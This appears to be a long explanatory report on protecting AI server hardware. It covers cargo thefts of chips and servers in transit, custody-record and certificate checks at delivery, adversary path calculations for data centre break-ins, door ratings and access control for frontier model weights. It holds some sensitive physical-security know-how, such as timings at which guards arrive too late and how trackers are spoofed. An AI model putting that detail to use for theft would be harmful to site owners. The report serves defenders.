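Some chips are stolen before they are built into servers. In December 2024, thieves took more than $7 million of NVIDIA chips from a California warehouse within a day of their scheduled delivery to the server maker Supermicro, according to *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026). A custody record that began at final assembly would not have included them.

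In July 2025 a thief in Reno, Nevada, waited until the last worker had left a warehouse, hitched his cab to a plain white trailer and drove off. According to a police report cited in the Washington Post's *How cargo thieves are stealing millions of dollars in tech hardware* (2026), the theft took 14 minutes and the trailer held an estimated $9.5 million of Apple products and $6 million of AMD chips. A detective found the trailer's tracker by the highway. Two weeks later police found the trailer empty in California, and the goods were still missing in March 2026.

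In the best-documented large theft, a man walked into a shipping company in Salt Lake City in September 2025 and posed as the driver for a load to El Paso, Texas. He agreed to let the company track his phone, but the signal stopped about an hour short of El Paso. The trailer turned up days later in Irwindale, California, without its 40 AI server racks and 108,230 memory modules. The Post takes the contents from a notice that the freight industry circulated to help find the load, and puts the value at $31 million. The Utah Attorney General's office was investigating in March 2026. Techstrong.it's account credits the Post, so it isn't independent confirmation.

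Those "AI server racks" were almost certainly not complete machines. Forty GB200 NVL72 racks, at 1.36 tonnes each, would weigh 54 tonnes, while US federal law generally limits a loaded truck, including the vehicle, to about 36 tonnes. They would also have cost far more than $31 million. The racks were probably empty or partly fitted cabinets, with most of the value in the memory. If the cabinets were worth nothing, each memory module would be worth about $286.

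By October 2026 NBC News had reported the theft of more than $100 million in data centre equipment since June. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* summarises the NBC report and lists a $38 million theft in Reno this year, the largest loss among these cases. The stolen goods include servers, memory, drives, routers and cable. NBC does not mention GPUs by name, although some of the servers probably contained them.

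In two of NBC's cases, the shipper had paid for an escort. One trailer was carrying $13 million of server equipment to Fayetteville, Georgia, when a car hit the escort vehicle. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* adds that the escorts, who included off-duty police officers, had to stop while the trailer drove on. A load of rack components worth about $10 million, bound for Texas, disappeared the same way. An app was tracking that trailer, but investigators found that someone had apparently fed it false coordinates.

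WIRED had described two similar attacks in August. According to TechSpot, one driver rear-ended an escort car and another spun one off the road, and neither truck has been found. WIRED could not independently verify the incidents, though two people in freight security said they had heard of them. NBC and WIRED both relied on Gerardo Pachuca, a former Los Angeles sheriff's detective who now investigates cargo theft. His two cases in August may be the same as the two in October, even though the routes differ (WIRED's trucks were heading from Silicon Valley to Southern California), so there may not have been four separate attacks.

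Police recover some stolen equipment. In May 2026, California officers seized $4 million of allegedly stolen cargo, including data centre cooling equipment, and arrested one person. In June, the state's highway patrol recovered $2.2 million of goods from three thefts, including eight pallets of server switches made for Meta, and officers near Chicago found about $1 million of data centre equipment and $300,000 of copper wire. The Manhattan District Attorney also announced an indictment that month over nearly $5 million of goods that a ring had allegedly stolen by posing as legitimate carriers. Verisk helped investigate the case. But TechSpot also reports the alleged theft in April of 34,560 optical cables and 96 switch modules on their way from Mississippi to Texas, with no sign that they were recovered.

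### What the theft figures count

The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026), a public warning from 30 April, reports that confirmed thefts in the United States and Canada rose by 18 per cent in 2025, which seems to contradict the slight fall in CargoNet's total for the year. But the FBI's figures match those in Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses Surge to Estimated $725 Million in 2025* (2026), published three months earlier, so the two appear to use the same data.

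| Period | All events | Thefts among them | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3,607 | 2,243 confirmed | About $454 million (calculated from the average) |
| 2025 | 3,594 | 2,646 confirmed | Nearly $725 million |
| January to March 2026 | 767 | 596 confirmed | $131.6 million |
| April to June 2026 | 677 | 378 thefts and 158 fictitious pickups | $304.6 million |

The difference arises because CargoNet's events include all kinds of supply-chain crime, not only confirmed thefts. Other events, presumably attempts and frauds in which no freight disappeared, fell from 1,364 in 2024 to 948 in 2025, which offset the 403 additional thefts. Verisk's *Incident Volume Falls as Organized Crime Reshapes Cargo Theft Landscape* (2026) shows the same pattern in early 2026, when total events fell by 5.3 per cent from a year earlier but confirmed thefts rose by 41.

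By the second quarter the number of thefts was falling. Verisk attributes this partly to fewer schemes in which criminals buy a reputable trucking company and steal its freight, and partly to fewer thefts of unattended trailers. Fictitious pickups, in which an impostor collects the load, fell only slightly, from 165 to 158. Over the first nine months of 2026, reported thefts were down 25 per cent and the average value was up 72 per cent, according to Claims Journal's *Cargo Theft Losses Rise Despite Drop in Reported Incidents* (2026).

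Late reports also change the counts. CargoNet first reported 3,625 incidents for 2024, in Verisk's *Cargo Theft Surges to Record Levels in 2024* (2025), while Rogelberg gives 3,854 for the same year. Comparing 3,854 with the 3,594 incidents for 2025 shows a fall of 7 per cent, which is probably due only to late reporting. The table uses the same cut-off date for both years.

The loss figures deserve more caution than the counts. For 2025:

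2,646 confirmed thefts × $273,990 average value = $724,977,540

This matches the published total, so CargoNet apparently assigns the average to every theft whose value nobody reported. The method is reasonable when most thefts are of similar size. But Verisk says a few multimillion-dollar losses pulled the average up to $564,009 in the second quarter of 2026. If only half of the thefts had a reported value, one theft of $38 million would add about $76 million to the estimate. Losses very likely rose, but the reported doubling is less reliable than it looks. The estimate could also miss some losses, because police may record a stolen trailer as vehicle theft, and the theft may then never reach CargoNet's data.

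### Where the equipment goes

Most of what is publicly known about where stolen hardware ends up comes from recoveries inside the United States. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend County Deputies Seize $700K in Stolen Dell Servers* reports that someone used fraud to intercept 122 servers in Arizona in September 2025. Within a month, police traced them through an online listing to a Texas storage unit and matched their serial numbers. The seller cooperated, and investigators believe he had also been deceived.

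The evidence is weaker for the biggest thefts. Law enforcement officials believe that much of the equipment goes to countries under US export controls, including China, and that the thieves often have buyers before the theft. Scott Cornell, who chairs the American branch of a freight-security association, estimates that six or seven in ten stolen shipments of all kinds end up overseas. Investigators told WIRED that stolen components had sent location signals suggesting foreign destinations. But IBTimes UK notes that nobody has publicly established where individual stolen shipments went.

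Stolen goods normally sell at a steep discount, but Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* reports that NVIDIA's DGX B300 server costs over $1.1 million on the Chinese black market, against roughly $550,000 in the United States. That price gap gives thieves a motive to export stolen accelerators, which makes export plausible. It is much weaker evidence that they export copper wire or cooling equipment, which they can sell at home. The recoveries can't show how much is exported, because police mostly find goods that stayed in the country.

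### Carriers, trackers and seals

Each defence answers a particular failure, and the most expensive thefts usually got past a defence meant for a different one.

According to the FBI notice, the impostors break into the email and booking accounts of brokers and carriers, accept real shipments under a legitimate carrier's name, and alter the bill of lading to send the load elsewhere. The drivers who collect it may not know the full scheme. The FBI therefore advises companies to confirm every pickup through a second channel before releasing a load. In practice, a shipping clerk calls the carrier to confirm that it booked the job with that driver and truck.

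The clerk has to use a telephone number from the company's own files, as Verisk recommends. The number in the booking email may belong to the thief, and so may the one in the federal carrier register, because criminals have changed contact details there. The check can fail even with the right number if criminals control the carrier's internet telephone system, which Verisk lists among their targets. For a load worth millions, the clerk should probably ask by name for someone the shipper already knows.

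Calling the carrier doesn't help when criminals own it, because the person who answers will truthfully confirm the booking. Pachuca said both escorted trucks in WIRED's report used recently sold registration numbers. The remedy is to refuse carriers whose ownership, insurance or contact details have just changed, and to forbid subcontracting. The FBI recommends photographing the driver, licence, plates and cab because the photographs help investigators afterwards, though they won't stop a good impostor.

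Checks at pickup also don't stop someone who redirects the load later. In a 2019 case described by the Justice Department, someone changed the delivery instructions for about $100,000 of computers and electronics bound for a Texas college. The carrier held them at its warehouse, where a man arrived with a fake driving licence and college identity card. The case ended in a prison sentence. Verisk expects more such thefts in 2026 because they bypass the screening of carriers. A shipper can let only two named employees change an address and have the carrier call the original recipient before acting on a change.

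The main standards for protecting unattended trailers come from the Transported Asset Protection Association (TAPA), the trade body whose American branch Cornell chairs. Its Facility Security Requirements cover warehouses and yards at levels A (strictest) to C. Its Trucking Security Requirements cover vehicles at levels 1 (strictest) to 3, and another standard covers parking. The rules cover alarms, locks, cameras, tracking and training, and independent auditors certify the higher levels. The standards are voluntary, so a server buyer has to write the level it wants into the freight contract.

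They address thefts like the one in Reno and another at a truck stop in Ash Fork, Arizona, where two vans had followed a load of technology from California. Transport Topics' *Cargo Thieves Target Truckers on I-40 in Arizona* reports that the thieves waited until both drivers had gone into the store, then moved four pallets in 11 minutes. Secure parking, or one driver staying in the cab, would have made the theft harder. A TAPA certificate doesn't protect against impostors, who can use a certified carrier's name along with the rest of its identity.

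Plain trailers are sensible but give limited protection. Rogelberg's *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (2026) shows that a logo can attract thieves. The Reno trailer had no markings, but the thief still seemed to know what was in it, presumably because someone had seen the schedule. One of Pachuca's clients installed number-plate cameras and found people watching its site for valuable trailers.

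Trackers help when a truck leaves its route, unless the thief finds or spoofs them. In Reno the thief discarded the trailer's tracker, and in Salt Lake City the company was tracking a phone, which showed only the phone's own location. An independent tracker is hidden inside the goods and reports to the shipper through its own connection. The NICB's *Man caught on I-75 with nearly $2M in iPhones* (March 2026) described how signals from AirTags packed with stolen phones helped Florida police stop the rental truck carrying them.

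Two trackers of different types are better than one, because a false position from one will not match the other's. Someone also has to monitor the trackers. In September 2025, a monitoring centre noticed a truckload of computers worth $1.4 million moving oddly in the early morning, and the case led to eight arrests, according to FreightCaviar's *Eight Arrested in $1.4 Million Los Angeles Cargo Theft Bust* (2025). An escort can watch the truck on the road, but if the driver is in on the theft, one collision is enough to lose the truck.

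Seals help reveal tampering in loads that arrive, but they don't stop a thief who keeps the whole trailer. In a 2023 case, for example, a driver admitted to police that he had cut a seal to see what he was carrying (Fox 11 Los Angeles, *$4 million worth of computers stolen in LA*, 2023). Someone who wants to take a few parts, or alter a server and send it on, has to close the trailer with a new seal. If that person has altered the paperwork too, the new seal's number will match it, but it won't match a number that the shipper sent directly to the receiving dock.

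### Showing that the server is unaltered

A matching seal shows at most that nobody opened the trailer after the shipper closed it. The receiver still needs evidence about the machine itself. The most practical source is a platform certificate, a list of components that the manufacturer digitally signs and ties to one particular machine. NIST's SP 1800-34, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, demonstrates the method with laptops and servers from several makers.

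At the factory, a program reads the make, model and serial number of each component. It also reads the identity of the Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip on the mainboard that holds a private key which should never leave it. The manufacturer signs the list. When the server arrives, the receiver starts it on an isolated network and runs a similar program, which checks the signature, verifies that the security chip has the right key, and compares the installed components with the list. This comparison can reveal a swapped drive, for example. A further check compares fingerprints of the firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine, with values from the manufacturer.

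The method is quick enough to use on every server, but the program relies on what components report about themselves. It would miss a counterfeit that reports the original's serial number, or an added device that doesn't report its presence. If someone altered the server before the factory signed the list, the altered server would match its certificate. A server's certificate also doesn't necessarily cover every accelerator inside it, so the buyer should ask for accelerators and drives to be listed explicitly. Legitimate changes also need a record. An integrator that adds memory on the way has to issue a signed supplement, or the receiver will find a mismatch that isn't a sign of tampering.

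The buyer has to ask for all this before placing the order. SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply-chain risk, applies the controls of SP 800-53 to suppliers. Under that guide, PE-16 covers transport security and the validation of delivered components. SP 800-53 also has an optional control, SR-4(3), under which an organisation validates that what it received is genuine and unaltered.

Physical inspection can find what a certificate misses. Staff open the casing, compare the boards with reference photographs and perhaps X-ray some of them. This takes too long for every machine, so most sites will inspect a sample, and it's easy to overestimate what a sample proves. Suppose that 40 racks arrive with 18 compute trays each, 720 in all, and staff inspect 20 trays chosen at random. If a supplier has fitted the wrong part in 36 trays, the chance of picking at least one of them is about 65 per cent.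 If an attacker has altered a single tray:

20 ÷ 720 ≈ 0.028

The inspection then has less than a 3 per cent chance of including it, and the inspector might still not recognise the alteration. Sampling works well against careless suppliers and widespread counterfeits, but the receiver is more likely to catch a targeted alteration by checking every certificate and focusing inspections on machines whose custody record has a gap. Staff should draw any random sample after delivery, so that nobody along the route knows which trays they will open.

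### A custody record with a mismatch

Take an invented shipment of twelve servers, each worth $550,000, in twelve sealed crates. When the truck leaves the factory, the shipper sends the trailer's seal number, a photograph of the seal and the crate list directly to the data centre. The record then runs as follows:

| Time | Place | Seal number read | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 14:10 | Factory dock | 5520417 | Shipping clerk and driver |
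| Tuesday 17:35 | Warehouse, arrival | 5520417 | Driver and warehouse clerk |
| Wednesday 07:50 | Warehouse, departure | 5520417 | Warehouse clerk and second driver |
| Wednesday 16:20 | Data centre dock | 5520471 | None yet |

The last two digits are swapped. The driver's bill of lading also lists 5520471, so a clerk who compared the seal only with the paperwork would have accepted the load. The swap could still be an innocent mistake at the factory. The receiving staff leave the seal closed, put the trailer in a guarded bay, photograph the seal and the papers, and record the driver's details. Then they call the factory and the warehouse using phone numbers from their own files.

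The shipper's photograph shows seal number 5520417, which rules out a mistake at the factory. Somebody has replaced the seal and the paperwork. If the warehouse clerk read the seal itself on Wednesday morning, the swap happened on the last leg, where the hidden tracker logged a 50-minute stop off the planned route. If the clerk only copied Tuesday's entry, the swap could also have happened at the warehouse.

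Two staff members now cut the seal together, keep it as evidence and count the crates. All twelve are there, and every crate seal matches the list except the one on crate 7. The receiver writes both discrepancies on the bill of lading before signing it, because signing without noting them could weaken a later insurance claim. The receiver also informs the shipper, the insurer and the police.

The server from crate 7 stays switched off, because starting it might run planted code and spoil the evidence. Investigators open the casing, compare the labels with the packing record, and find one drive whose serial number isn't listed. An ordinary thief would probably have taken the $550,000 server rather than swap one drive, so most likely somebody wanted this machine to reach the rack. The receiver never puts the server into service, even if tests of the drive find nothing.

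The receiver drops the sampling plan for the other eleven, checks every platform certificate on an isolated network and opens every casing. An ordinary cloud provider could reasonably install them if they pass. A site that will hold frontier model weights and expects attackers with a state's resources should send back all twelve.

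## Delaying an intruder until guards arrive

A server that passes inspection may stay in its rack for years, and the site has to protect it throughout with fences, walls, doors, alarms and guards. Someone with the right tools and enough time can get through any door, so designers of secure sites plan for the guards to arrive before the intruder has finished.

An alarm can stop a theft only if, when it sounds, the intruder still needs more time than the guards do. Suppose a door takes ten minutes to break through, the thief needs two more minutes inside, and the guards need five to arrive. If a sensor picks up the first blow, the guards get there with seven minutes to spare. If the alarm sounds only when the door opens, they arrive three minutes late, and the strength of the door has made no difference. Security engineers call this timely detection. The owner still learns of the theft from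 a late alarm, but the guards can't prevent it.

### A method from nuclear security

Sandia, a US government laboratory, turned the principle into a calculation for nuclear sites in the 1970s. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, called it the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, and it was simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator. The analyst chooses one path that an intruder might take, divides it into tasks, and enters:

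- the probability of detecting the intruder at each task
- the average time each task takes, and how much that time varies
- the probability that an alarm message gets through to the guards
- the average time the guards need to respond, and how much it varies

The result is the probability of interruption, the chance that enough guards reach the intruder before the last task is complete.

Sandia's training course for security staff uses a simpler version with fixed times. As Matter, Rodriguez and Snell (2007), in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, explain, the analyst starts at the end of the path and adds up the delays backwards until the total exceeds the guards' response time. The last alarm before that point is the critical detection point. Any alarm after it comes too late to count. If the timely alarms have detection probabilities P₁ to Pₖ, then:

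probability of interruption = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₖ)

The product is the chance that every timely alarm misses the intruder. A sensible intruder would therefore move quietly, even if slowly, up to the critical detection point and hurry after it.

Each detection probability is the chance that the sensor notices the intruder, the signal reaches the control room, and the person there judges it to be real. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the combined probability is 86 per cent. The response time runs from the alarm until enough guards confront the intruder, so it includes checking the alarm, calling the guards and getting them ready, as well as their travel. Matter and colleagues advise using a time that the guards can reliably meet, which will normally be longer than their average.

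An example in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) shows how much response time can matter. A saboteur crosses a yard under a camera with a 30 per cent chance of detection, then passes two doors with sensors that detect 97 per cent of intruders. If the guards need four minutes to respond, the probability of interruption is 0.35. A better camera, with an 80 per cent chance of detection, raises it to 0.75. Keeping the old camera but halving the response time raises it to 0.91. The alarm on the outer door leaves the guards about 3.6 minutes, which is normally too little for a four-minute response but plenty for a two-minute one.

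### An invented data centre

This example site and its figures are invented. A thief has to cross a fence, break through an outer door and the door of the machine hall, take a server out of its rack, and leave. Each barrier has a sensor that can detect the thief as they start to get through it, and the guards need 300 seconds to arrive.

| Task | Delay | Probability of detection | Time left, if the target is a server | Time left, if the target is a drive |
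|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 20 s | 0.5 | 460 s | 310 s |
| Outer door | 80 s | 0.9 | 440 s | 290 s |
| Hall door | 120 s | 0.9 | 360 s | 210 s |
| Removing the target | 180 s for a server, 30 s for a drive | None | 240 s | 90 s |
| Leaving | 60 s | None | 60 s | 60 s |

For the server, all three alarms leave more than 300 seconds, so the guards fail only if all three sensors miss the thief:

1 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.995

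If the thief wants only a drive, removing it takes 30 seconds instead of 180, so the guards have two and a half minutes less to respond to each alarm. Only the fence alarm still comes early enough, with ten seconds to spare, and the probability of interruption falls to 0.5. Both door sensors will probably go off, but guards responding to them will arrive after the thief has left. If the guards can respond in 200 seconds, all three alarms come early enough again and the probability returns to 0.995.

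There are other ways to improve the result for the drive, and some ways to make it worse:

| Change to the example | Server | Drive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| Guards need 200 s | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Fence sensor detects 90 per cent of intruders | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| A locked cabinet at the rack adds 60 s | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| Sensors react only once the thief is through each barrier | 0.95 | 0 |

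The locked cabinet works because its extra minute comes after all the alarms. The same minute added at the fence would leave the drive's figure at 0.5, since only the fence alarm comes before it. The last row is the most worrying, because a simple contact switch on a door reacts only when the door opens. To detect an attack at its start, a site needs something like a vibration sensor or a monitored camera.

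These figures include the time the thief takes to leave, when guards might still recover the item. Matter and colleagues also describe a stricter goal: interrupting the thief before the item leaves its place. Under that goal, the fence alarm gives guards only 250 seconds to protect the drive, so guards who need 300 arrive too late. The stricter goal is probably the right one for unencrypted drives, which a thief could hide or hand to somebody else on the way out.

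### Assumptions behind the figure

The calculation assumes that the detections are independent (one sensor's failure doesn't make another's more likely), that the alarms reliably get through, and that the guards can stop the thief when they arrive. All three assumptions can easily fail. If the three alarms share one line to the control room, and that line fails one time in ten, the figure for the server drops from 0.995 to about 0.90. It would drop by a similar amount if the control room operator had stopped believing alarms after a week of false ones.

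Bennett and Sasser assume that the responders can at least delay the intruder until others arrive, and leave the size of the force to be worked out separately. At a commercial data centre, the guards may have orders only to observe and call the police. The response time to use in the calculation is then that of the police, which could easily be several times longer than the guards'.

Sandia's course defines the probability of neutralisation as the chance that the guards gain control of the intruders after interrupting them. Multiplying this by the probability of interruption gives an estimate of the whole system's effectiveness. But Sandia already called that shortcut "now-discredited" in its 2007 course slides, and analysts by then normally simulated a detailed attack instead. In the Chicago burglary that RAND described, the attackers incapacitated the guard, so early detection would have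 achieved little unless someone else was ready to respond.

The method also evaluates only one path at a time, while a thief can choose among many. Matter and colleagues therefore use the lowest figure for any path as the site's figure. They draw the site as a series of areas with every door, wall, duct and gate between them, and a computer program compares the routes. A thief has to get in and out, so a site with 20 possible routes to the target has 400 combinations to check.

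Data centres move so much air and water that their ducts and pipes can provide unusual routes in and out. In *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023), the UK's National Protective Security Authority recommends grilles or cages on any duct or pipe that a person could get through. It also suggests covering smaller ducts with mesh, because someone could use them to pass items out of a secure area without going through the checks. A drive would fit through many openings that are too small for a person.

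A single number can also look more certain than the guesses behind it. *Adversary Path Analysis of a Physical Protection Design Using a Stochastic Approach* runs the calculation many times with varying inputs to produce a range instead. It also models an outsider who has help from an insider. Insiders with valid badges are hard to model in any version of the calculation, because they can pass most barriers without delay and without setting off an alarm.

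For forcible theft, NPSA recommends deterring, detecting and delaying the attacker. For espionage, it emphasizes barriers, access control and detection as close to the asset as possible, rather than relying on delay. A spy who has planted a device may have succeeded even if guards catch them on the way out, unless the guards work out what the spy did.

### Barriers rated in minutes

An analyst needs realistic delay times, and laboratory ratings are one source for doors, cabinets and fences. BRE Global's *LPS 1175* (2020), a British standard for testing security products, gives each product a letter and a number. The letter, from A to H, identifies the tool kit the testers used and how many people attacked, which is one for kits A to E and two for F to H. The number is the minimum delay in minutes, which can be 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 or 20.

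A door rated A5 and a door rated G5 both hold for five minutes, but against very different attackers. As a rough guide, BRE Global associates kits A and B with homes and low-risk businesses, C and D with ordinary commercial risks, E and F with high security, and G and H with extremely high security. The owner would need a door with a three-minute rating to justify the 120 seconds assumed for the hall door in the example, because the next rating down is only one minute.

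The clock in these tests runs only while someone is using a tool on the product, not while the testers rest or change tools, so a real break-in by people of similar skill could take longer than the rating. BRE Global expects buyers to get long delays from several layers. It suggests that two F5 products are a more likely way to hold off an F-level attack for ten minutes than a single F10 product. In a data centre, the second layer could be a cage or cabinet around the racks, which also gives the owner another place to put a sensor.

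The rating applies only when the door is properly locked. BRE Global gives no credit to a door whose electronic lock releases when the power fails, because anyone can then open it without force. Owners often choose such locks so that people can escape a fire, and may have to provide a separate way out to do without them. The tests also don't cover explosives, gunfire, chemicals or vehicles, or climbing over or tunnelling under a fence. A fence's rating therefore gives the time needed to break through it, which may be far longer than the time needed to climb it.

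The European standard EN 1627 has six resistance classes, each of which fixes both the tools and the time. According to BFH's *Testing services for burglary resistance*, from a Swiss university laboratory, the lowest class assumes an opportunist who uses physical force and small tools, has little time and avoids noise. Two suppliers, in Thermosash's *Resistance Classes According to DIN EN 1627-1630* (2022) and Sitec's *What is burglary resistance?*, list these times for the others:

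| EN 1627 class | Resistance time | Total test time |
|---|---|---|
| RC2 | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |
| RC3 | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| RC4 | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| RC5 | 15 minutes | 40 minutes |
| RC6 | 20 minutes | 50 minutes |

The resistance time is the figure to use in the calculation. Using the total test time instead would overstate the delay from an RC2 door by a factor of five.

The UK committee voted against the European standards behind these classes and appealed against their ratification, according to the foreword to BSI's *Pedestrian doorsets, windows, curtain walling, grilles and shutters* (2021), the UK edition of the manual attack test. The committee argued that the standards miss ways that burglars in Britain attack locks, and that different tests of the same product may not give the same result. BSI still had to publish the standards because it is a member of the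 European standards body.

The test excludes walls and roofs and doesn't assess how well a door is fixed to the building. It also excludes industrial doors for goods and vehicles, so a data centre's owner can't use an EN 1627 class for the usual loading-bay door, the obvious way out for anything too heavy to carry. LPS 1175 does cover walls and shutters, but its door ratings assume that the surrounding wall is at least as strong. If a machine hall has a tested door in a thin partition, the analyst should use the partition's delay.

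### The alarm response rule in ICD 705

Laboratory ratings cover delay, while some rules for government buildings limit how long guards can take to respond. The SL5 Standard cites ICD 705, the directive for US intelligence rooms, as giving responders 5 minutes to answer an alarm in a room with open storage and 15 minutes in one with closed storage. Open storage means that protected material is accessible outside containers. In closed storage, staff lock the material in government-approved containers when the room is empty.

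The longer limit makes sense because a thief must also open the approved container. A running AI server presumably counts as open storage, since it has to stay connected to power and cooling and can't be locked in a safe overnight. Its guards would therefore have 5 minutes (300 seconds) to arrive, the same as in the invented example. In that example, guards who took the full 5 minutes would have a 0.995 chance of interrupting the theft of a server, but only a 0.5 chance for a drive. Guards who took 15 minutes would miss both thefts, because the whole burglary takes less than eight.

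A site can therefore meet the response limit and still respond too slowly for its layout. The directive partly addresses this through "security in depth", which means fences, building access controls and controlled areas that raise the chance of detecting an intruder before they reach the protected room. Inside, the draft requires sensors at every entry point and motion detection. For a laboratory protecting drives, the outer layers are probably more important, because an alarm inside the hall may leave guards less than two minutes.

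### What large operators say they do

The biggest cloud companies publish descriptions of their own security. These are written partly to reassure customers, but they give some idea of the usual layers.

Google says it has six layers of physical security. The outermost has signs and fencing at the property boundary, followed by an anti-climb fence, a vehicle crash barrier, overlapping thermal cameras and guards who patrol day and night. Google Cloud adds that its sites use laser-based intrusion detection, and that the company also keeps some servers in data centres run by others. Microsoft lists fencing, locked server racks, alarms, and cameras covering the perimeter, shipping bays, server cages and aisles. It also says that trained security officers staff the entrance and patrol the site, and that someone always monitors the cameras inside.

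Thermal cameras at the perimeter can provide the early alarm needed to stop a theft of drives, and locked racks add delay after every alarm. Crash barriers may also slow thieves on the way out, because thieves who can't bring a vehicle to the door have to carry everything. They couldn't carry a complete rack, and even a 29 kg compute tray would slow their walk to the fence.

But a list of layers doesn't show a customer how many seconds each one adds or how long the guards take to arrive. The layers may also differ between sites. AWS's *Perimeter Layer* says that its outer security features, such as guards, fencing and intrusion detection, vary "depending on the location". NPSA says that data centre customers should receive security details under a non-disclosure agreement when they tender for a contract. That is when to ask for the guards' measured response time at the particular site, including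 nights and weekends, and for the delay that remains after the first reliable alarm.

### Break-ins at working sites

Few public accounts of real burglaries are detailed enough to test the theory. The repeated break-ins at RAND's Chicago site suggest that whatever its owner changed after the earlier ones wasn't enough. In Iceland, thieves took cryptocurrency-mining hardware from data centres in 2017 and 2018. Mining machines are a useful comparison for accelerators because thieves value them for the computing they can do elsewhere, so encrypting the drives would not have removed the motive.

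These cases show that thieves have taken computers from working data centres, but not how often this happens or how many attempts fail at the fence. To check a calculation against a real burglary, an analyst would need to know when the first alarm sounded, how long each barrier held and when the guards arrived. Owners have good reasons to keep those details private.

Disclosure laws do little to fill the gap. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) notes that US operators may have to disclose some incidents under more than 50 state breach-notification laws or under federal requirements. The state laws mainly concern personal data, so the theft of an accelerator that held no such data might never appear in a public notice. The cargo-theft figures don't fill the gap either, because they count stolen freight.

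The physical attacks from 2026 that Bloomberg Government describes had a purpose other than theft. In March, drones hit AWS data centres in the Middle East and caused temporary outages. Fences and rated doors don't protect against drones, and spending on drone defence may do nothing to prevent theft. Some former officials and people in the industry want data centre security to be closer to that of nuclear plants. As of April, the US administration had given no sign that it wanted new security requirements, which leaves the choice largely to the owners.

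### Testing the site with a mock intruder

An owner can make up for some of the missing evidence by simulating a break-in. Matter and colleagues describe several kinds of exercise for nuclear sites. In a tabletop exercise, security managers, operators and guards talk through an attack over a map or model. A limited-scope performance test checks one part of the system, such as the sensors on a fence or the time guards need to reach a door. In a force-on-force exercise, a team plays the attackers against the actual response force.

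A data centre could adapt the limited tests fairly cheaply. A tester approaches the fence at night while an observer records whether the alarm sounds, how long the control room takes to judge it, and when the guards arrive. Another tester carries a dummy compute tray of the right weight from the hall to the boundary while someone times the trip. The manufacturer's test or a test on a spare door can provide the time needed to break through a door, so nobody needs to break the real ones.

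The testers need written authorisation from the owner, and in a colocation facility from the landlord as well, since the landlord's guards will respond. Somebody on site should know about the test and be able to stop it before anyone gets hurt, especially if the guards carry weapons. The guards on duty shouldn't know in advance, or the test will measure how fast they respond when they expect an intruder.

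A handful of tests can't establish a detection probability precisely. Suppose a fence sensor detects the tester in nine of ten tests, and the owner enters 0.9 in the calculation. A sensor that detects only seven intruders in ten would do at least that well in about 15 per cent of such trials. Response times are easier to learn from, because even one slow response is informative. If the guards in the invented example took 320 seconds to respond one Sunday night, they could not have caught the drive thief that night.

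## Controlling who enters and what leaves

Doors and alarms meant for burglars do little against a technician with a valid badge. According to Uptime Institute's *Managing data center access* (2019), customers, vendors and facility staff have to enter even the most sensitive halls for maintenance. The site therefore has to control what they do inside and what they carry out.

Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres, found that about one in five sites in its network had an attempt at site access between 2012 and 2017, and about one in ten had an attempted perimeter breach. The seven owners and operators it interviewed in depth mostly reported policy violations. The survey figures count attempts to get in, so they don't measure how often people already admitted to a site stole from it.

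### A visit from approval to exit

Before an outside technician comes to replace a part, whoever is responsible for the hall approves the technician by name, for one area and a few hours. Universities publish their rules for such visits more readily than companies do. For example, George Mason University's *Data Center Physical Environmental and Operational Controls Standards* requires contractors to coordinate their work with the centre's manager or the operator on duty.

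Access also has to be revoked when a person no longer needs it. At George Mason, the operator revokes access immediately when the person's manager asks, but a manager may forget to ask. San José State University's *Standard Data Center Security* (2024) adds a yearly audit of key cards, though an overlooked card could still open doors for almost a year.

NIST's notes on control PE-3, which Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *PE-3 Physical Access Control* reproduces, don't count contractors with permanent credentials as visitors. Under that definition, a site that escorts only visitors will let these contractors walk around alone. Long-serving contractors arguably need closer watching, since they know when the hall is quiet and which cupboard holds the spares.

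At reception, a guard compares the technician's identity document with the approved list and issues a badge that works only with a PIN or a fingerprint. A uniform shouldn't count as identification, because people have posed as cleaners, as happened at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank. San José State gives cleaners and other service workers no electronic access to its locked data centre rooms, so a member of staff has to let them in.

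The technician then goes through a vestibule, whose interlocking doors make it hard to follow someone else in. Many access systems also reject a badge that enters twice without leaving, which stops an employee from passing it back to a friend. That software can't detect a person who slips in without using a badge, so the vestibule is still needed, and neither measure checks what is in the technician's bag.

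Inside the facility, an escort stays close enough to see the technician's hands. The escort should understand the job, because someone who can't tell a drive from a network module can confirm only that the technician worked in the right aisle. The work order lists the rack, the tray, the part and its serial number. If the technician starts opening a different tray, the escort stops the work until somebody approves the change.

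A guard at the exit checks bags, tools and any removed parts. A bag search would miss a drive in a pocket, so the exit also needs a metal detector. Visitors have to leave phones and other personal electronics outside, because otherwise almost everyone would set it off. Coram, an access control vendor, lists metal detection among the usual controls at the building entrance, but for custody it matters more at the exit.

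The last step is to account for the parts before the technician leaves. If two new drives went in and the technician fitted one, staff should be able to see both the spare and the old drive. Staff can sort out a mistake at this point with a few minutes of searching, but by the next morning they could have to call the technician's employer, and perhaps the police.

### The SL5 rules and ordinary practice

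The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is much stricter in its hardened Red Zones. It sorts employees into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by how much access they have. SenL-5 is for the custodians of the weights.

| | SL5 draft, in Red Zones | Ordinary practice |
|---|---|---|
| Unescorted entry | SenL-5 holders only | Staff and contractors whose jobs require it |
| People present | Two authorised people at all times | Often one; Coram suggests two for sensitive zones |
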